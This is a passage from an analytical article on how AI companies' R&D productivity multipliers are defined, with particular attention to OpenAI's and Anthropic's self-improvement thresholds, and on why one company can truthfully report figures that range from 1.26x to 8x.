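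OpenAI's threshold is much higher than Anthropic's on any of these readings. If the pace without AI hasn't changed, algorithms account for half of progress, and training compute keeps growing as before, AI would have to make algorithmic progress 9 times as fast to reach OpenAI's fivefold rise and 3 times as fast to reach Anthropic's doubling.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the threshold isn't measurable, because OpenAI doesn't define a "generational improvement" or say how many months "several" means. It also argues that both indicators would trigger too late. It proposes halting development when METR's time horizon reaches two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. That would be easier to check than a generation of progress, but it would be a threshold for ability, so a company could cross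 it by buying more chips, which Anthropic's wording is meant to avoid.

OpenAI has since published one candidate for a common measure of progress. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI released the history of its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI wants to use perplexity, together with other evaluations, as a basis for limits on capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The values also come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's own threshold uses the step from o1 to o3 as an example, but perplexity is a poor way to judge that step because it was largely an improvement in reasoning.

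The fivefold rule may not last. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework, though in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version. The same month, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". That statement is about autonomy and doesn't show how OpenAI's pace compares with 2024.

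### Why a high multiplier need not mean continuing acceleration

The multiplier describes how much AI helps at one moment. Whether progress keeps accelerating by itself depends on how much more AI helps each time it improves. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a condition on three quantities:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

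If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even when staff and compute stay fixed. If it is exactly 1, growth is steady and exponential, and if it is below 1, growth slows down.

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so efficiency has doubled with each doubling of research effort. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 index points. To keep progress at the same pace with no new staff or chips, the improved AI must therefore double research effort for every 4.5 points it gains, or about 15% per point, compounded.

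The table shows two imaginary developers with fixed staff and compute. Each doubles its algorithmic efficiency three times, and the first doubling takes six months. For developer A, the product is 0.56, close to the current estimate. For developer B, it is 1.2.

| Doubling of efficiency | A: multiplier at the start | A: months needed | B: multiplier at the start | B: months needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
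| 1 | 4.0x | 6.0 | 1.1x | 6.0 |
| 2 | 5.9x | 8.1 | 2.5x | 5.2 |
| 3 | 8.7x | 11.0 | 5.8x | 4.5 |

Developer A has the higher multiplier throughout, and it keeps rising. A still slows down, because each doubling of efficiency makes the next one twice as hard while AI adds only 48% more research effort. Developer B begins with almost no help from AI and speeds up anyway. (The multipliers leave out diminishing returns, as Kokotajlo and Lifland's do.)

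#### Is the gain per point really 9%?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain per point starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code and there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. If productivity rose fourfold over that range, as the staff survey suggests, the gain is about 9% per point. The rise needed to reach the threshold works out to about 12x.

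The 9% is more likely too high than too low. The survey may overstate the uplift, as they acknowledge, and labour is only one part of research effort. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labour, a fourfold labour uplift raises research effort about 2.1x, or 4.8% per point. The calculation also mixes two models, combining the 4x for Mythos Preview with the 16 points for Opus 4.8.

They also describe a way to estimate the gain from company budgets. Earlier research on the trade-off between training and running models implies that a one-point gain is worth roughly as much as running 15% to 30% more AI. If companies spend efficiently, the gain in research effort per point equals that 15% to 30% multiplied by the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI for research. A 9% gain per point would then require a share between 29% and 58%, and a 15% gain would require at least half. No company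 publishes its share. The trade-off figures are old and combine two studies, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests 9% is optimistic.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10x a year, as Ho guesses, and research inputs still triple, the return to research is 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, and the 9% would exceed it. But research inputs have probably also been growing faster lately, partly because companies run many more AI agents, and that raises the threshold again. The calibration uses growth rates for algorithms and inputs from roughly the same years, which is safer than combining a new figure with an old one.

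An average over 16 points is also weak evidence about the latest models. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they cite a comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. The figure in Anthropic's staff polls later doubled to about 12x. An informal poll can't establish that labour really doubled, but if it did, the condition would be met as long as the newer model scored less than about 2.5 points higher (calculated here with Greenblatt's exponent).

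A company could test the condition more directly by comparing successive models. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this calibration Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research at least 15% more productive.

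## Why one company can report very different multipliers

Suppose the staff of a hypothetical company merge eight times as much code per person as they did before they had AI, a rise of the size Anthropic has reported. Even if everyone in the company agrees on the facts, it could truthfully publish a multiplier of 8x, 2.8x, 1.8x, 1.5x or 1.26x. The last column repeats the calculation for a company with 64 times as much code.

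| Figure | Choice made at this step | From 8x code | From 64x code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code output | Count lines of code, each worth as much as before | 8x | 64x |
| Researcher uplift | Count all research work, of which coding used to be half | 2.8x | 8.0x |
| Algorithmic progress | Count research results, with experiment compute held fixed | 1.8x | 3.1x |
| Total AI progress | Include training compute, which would supply a third of progress without AI | 1.5x | 2.4x |
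| Gain over last year's tools | Remove only this year's AI, when last year's already gave 1.2x | 1.26x | 2.0x |

The second row uses Kwa's simple formula, and the third uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labour.

The 8x multiplier in the first row is 5.3 times the one in the fourth. Counting all research work instead of code divides the multiplier by 2.8, holding compute fixed divides it by another 1.6, and including training compute divides it by another 1.17. On a logarithmic scale, these changes account for about 62%, 28% and 9% of the gap, in that order.

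These shares depend on the order of the steps. Applying the exponent first, as if 8x code were 8x labour, gives 3.1x, and then correcting for the work that isn't coding gives 1.8x. The final multiplier is the same, but compute accounts for 56% of the gap and the task mix for 34%. The table's order is more natural because code is one part of the labour that researchers combine with compute.

The gap widens as AI gets more useful. If the company's code output rises another eightfold, to 64x, total progress rises only from 1.5x to 2.4x, and the first figure is 26 times the fourth. If algorithms supply two thirds of progress, the scope step can divide the number by at most 1.5, but the other two steps have no such limit. A company with 1.2x code would have a total multiplier of 1.03x, so the choice of definition hardly mattered when AI helped very little.

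### Disagreements about definitions and about facts

Real forecasters, unlike the people in the illustration, also disagree about the facts. Suppose they all accept the 8x and want to estimate the fourth figure, total AI progress. If coding used to take between a third and 60% of researchers' time, the labour exponent is between 0.3 and 0.7, and algorithms supply between half and two thirds of progress, total AI progress could be anywhere from 1.1x to 1.9x (arithmetic). That range is wide for a single quantity, but much narrower than the range from 1.5x to 8x that comes from definitions alone.

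You can resolve a disagreement about definitions by asking what each person means. In one online discussion, someone said that research engineers were already reporting speed-ups of more than 3x from AI, and that this should show up in the trend of AI capabilities. Another participant did not believe that algorithmic progress was three times as fast, and guessed that 3x faster coding might speed it up by about 30%. The first person replied that the 3x referred only to coding, and agreed about algorithmic progress. A smaller disagreement about facts remained. A third participant, who programs most days, put his own speed-up at 1.5x, or perhaps 2x in a good week.

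Kwa and Greenblatt disagree in a similar but less obvious way. Both use the same formula and exponent to estimate how much researcher uplift Anthropic would need to reach its threshold of doubling the pace of progress, but Kwa gets about 3.5x and Greenblatt about 5.3x. Kwa calculates the uplift needed to double algorithmic progress, while Greenblatt calculates the uplift needed to double total progress, part of which comes from training compute. Converted back into code output by arithmetic, Kwa's answer is 12x and Greenblatt's is 28x. Better data wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the threshold covers. Anthropic writes about the "overall pace" of its progress, so Greenblatt's version seems closer.

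Greenblatt and Kwa also disagree about a fact, the size of the serial labour acceleration at Anthropic. Greenblatt's best guess for April 2026 is about 1.55x, and Kwa's central estimate for the second quarter is about 2.5x. Greenblatt's number should be the higher one, because he counts all AI assistance and Kwa counts only help from coding agents.

By Kwa's formula, Greenblatt's uplift of 1.55x would mean that useful code had risen only 2.4x. The rest of the eightfold rise would have to be wordier code or code that wasn't much needed. Kwa thinks these effects are unlikely to be that large, but Nate Rush guesses that the real increase is 2.5x, which is very close to 2.4x. Anthropic could narrow this down by asking experienced engineers to look at a random sample of merged changes and judge how many lines a person would have written for each change, and whether the project would have suffered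 without it.

The difference is smaller for total progress. After the compute and scope steps, 1.55x becomes about 1.2x and 2.5x becomes about 1.4x.

### Greenblatt's 1.55x and Anthropic's 4x

Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55x is even further from the 4x in Anthropic's staff poll, and the gap may reflect disagreement about both the definition and the facts. He describes his estimate as low-confidence and low-precision, and he estimates about 1.75x for research engineering alone. He thinks reasonably informed Anthropic employees who have considered the question in some detail would answer closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

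METR suspects that the people in the poll were estimating a current-work speed-up. If so, Greenblatt could accept their answers without changing his own. Converting the 4x to a value uplift of 1.9x to 2.7x would account for roughly 40% to 80% of the gap between their estimate and his on a logarithmic scale (arithmetic). The remaining factor of 1.2 to 1.7 would be a disagreement about how useful AI is at Anthropic.

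However, Anthropic's later description of the poll makes this explanation less certain. *When AI builds itself* says that respondents compared their output with and without AI "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". If they took this literally, they left out the extra work that people do only because AI has made it easier. Speed on the old mix of work is normally the lowest of the measures, so a true 4x would imply a value uplift of at least 4x, and nearly the whole gap would be a disagreement about facts.

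Respondents may not have taken the question literally. Someone can work on the same project and still add dashboards and extra checks they would never have made by hand. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower than 4x, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the subtleties of the question.

Anthropic could find the source of the disagreement between Greenblatt and its employees by asking the same employees again, once in the original poll's words and once after explaining serial labour acceleration. If the explanation lowered their answers from 4x to about 1.5x, the disagreement would have been mostly about definitions, but if their answers stayed near 4x, it would be about the facts.

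That test still depends on people judging their own productivity. A second test would look at the work that isn't coding. In the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic ran the poll, code output per person was 5.8 times the baseline. By Kwa's formula, that is an uplift of 2.4x if AI helps only with code. By the same formula, reaching 4x would require AI to also make everything else researchers do, including meetings and deciding what to try next, about 2.8 times as fast. The speedup needed would be somewhat lower if the respondents' own code output had risen by more than the average. But a gain of that size in planning and communication should be easy to notice, and its absence would be a good reason to doubt the 4x.

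The answer would change people's forecasts. Greenblatt says that if he came to believe in a 4x serial acceleration, his median estimate for AI research parity would move from five years away to about two and a half. Most of that change would come from learning that AI is already more capable than he thought, rather than from expecting faster progress from the same starting point. He guesses that some people at Anthropic would lengthen their timelines if they learned that the uplift was much lower than they believed.

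### The AI Futures Project's survey

An older survey shows how easily people confuse labour and progress, even when the question asks about progress. Between November 2024 and March 2025, while preparing AI 2027, forecasters at the AI Futures Project asked a few researchers from leading AI companies an optional question: "What is the current productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance?"

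Eli Lifland first reported that four researchers put the speed-up at about 1.1x to 1.2x for their whole company. He later listed five answers of 1.05–1.1x, 1.15x, 1.2x, 1.3x and 2x. The lowest came from someone who had left the field's leading companies. Most of the answers date from November 2024, before coding agents came into wide use, so they aren't useful for estimating the multiplier in 2026.

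How the respondents understood the question still matters. Judging by their other answers, Lifland thought at least two of them had not understood the difference between faster labour and faster overall progress. He also expected researchers to underestimate how much of a labour speedup fails to carry over to overall progress, especially in a written survey where nobody discusses the question with them, so he considered the answers too high.

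If the median respondent meant that labour was 1.2 times as productive, Greenblatt's exponent would convert that to 1.11x for algorithmic progress, so the confusion would have inflated the answer by only about 9%. For someone with a labour uplift of 4x, the same mistake would nearly double the multiplier, from 2.1x to 4x. A survey question that was good enough in 2024 could therefore be badly misleading now.

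The baseline was also inconsistent. The survey compared current research with research that used no AI from after 2022. The cut-off was 2023 on the AI 2027 website and 2024 in the forecasting models behind the scenario. Lifland acknowledged that this was confusing, but he doubted that moving the cut-off from 2022 to 2023 made much difference, because the AI of 2023 wasn't very useful.

The website gave a multiplier of 1.05x for December 2024. When someone asked how the survey's 1.2x had become 1.05x, Lifland said the forecasters had probably made their estimate mostly independently and used the survey as a check. They also gave weight to their own views because they had thought about the question for longer than the respondents. That may have been reasonable, but a reader who saw only the 1.05x couldn't have known that it used a different baseline from the survey, treated labour differently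 and reflected the forecasters' own judgment.

Lifland suggested asking respondents to explain their reasoning, including how they get from labour to progress, and counting only those who show that they understand the step. This would make a small sample even smaller. It would be simpler to ask for both numbers, one for labour and one for progress. Anyone who gives the same answer to both has either forgotten about compute or believes that it isn't a bottleneck, and a follow-up question can establish which.

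### What a published figure has to specify

A reader needs six pieces of information to interpret a multiplier or to compare it with another.

- **Output.** The figure could describe lines of code, a person's work, algorithmic progress or total AI progress. In the illustration, this choice alone covers the range from 8x to 1.5x.
- **Baseline.** The reader has to know which AI the comparison removes. For measures such as code output, which compare the present with the past, the figure also needs a starting date. In Anthropic's post, the 8x is relative to 2021–2025 in one place and to 2024 in another. Output per engineer began to rise in 2025, so including that year makes the baseline higher. If output in 2025 was on average 1.5 times the earlier level, 8x over the five-year average would be 8.8x over 2024.
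- **Fixed inputs.** Kwa imagines compute growing eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5x. By Greenblatt's formula, research would be 5.1 times as fast as it would be with today's compute and no AI, but AI would have contributed only a factor of 2. A company could publish either number.
- **Type of uplift.** For any figure about labour, this means serial, parallel, current-work or value uplift. In METR's survey, the same people gave quite different answers for speed and for value.
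- **Period.** Anthropic's 8x is an average for the second quarter of 2026. Kwa fitted an exponential curve to the company's output and got more than 10x for the end of that quarter. Starting from 10x, the illustration would give a total multiplier of 1.6x instead of 1.5x.
- **Who estimated it, and how.** This includes the wording of the question, the number of people who answered, how widely they differed and which average the company used.

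The type of average can matter. For Claude Opus 4.6, 16 Anthropic employees reported productivity gains between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5x. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a geometric mean of about 4x. A geometric mean is lower than an ordinary mean whenever answers differ. If the Opus 4.6 figure is an ordinary mean, reported uplift probably grew by more than the roughly 60% found by dividing 4 by 2.5.

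Here is the list applied to the 4x as Anthropic presented it in June 2026.

| Item | What the post gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Output | How much people produce, on projects they would have worked on anyway | Whether "output" means finished tasks, research results or value |
| Baseline | No access to any AI models | Whether people lose AI suddenly or have time to adapt |
| Fixed inputs | Nothing | Whether compute is the same in both cases, and whether agents' use of it counts |
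| Type of uplift | A comparison of individual output | Whether the 4x is a gain in speed or in value |
| Period | March 2026, with Mythos Preview | How long respondents had been using the model |
| Estimator and method | The median of 130 employees from research teams | The exact question, the spread of answers and how many people declined to answer |

Anthropic discusses the poll's method further in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, but most readers will see the 4x figure without that context. The baseline and the period are reasonably clear. The most serious omission is which inputs were held fixed. Without that information, you can't convert the 4x into a multiplier for the company's progress, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it is one. Anthropic also warns in the post that the 8x figure for code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

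The two published descriptions of the poll don't quite match either. In April, Anthropic described a geometric mean of "productivity uplift" among technical staff, and in June it described the median output of people on research teams. Both averages could be close to 4x, but a reader can't tell from either description whether the question was about speed.

A company can also report no multiplier. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model "does not cross our threshold for dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". Such acceleration is the kind of progress that matters most for safety, but the statement gives only an upper limit. The company in the illustration could say the same at 1.2x code, when its total multiplier is 1.03x, and at 27x code, when the total is just below 2x.
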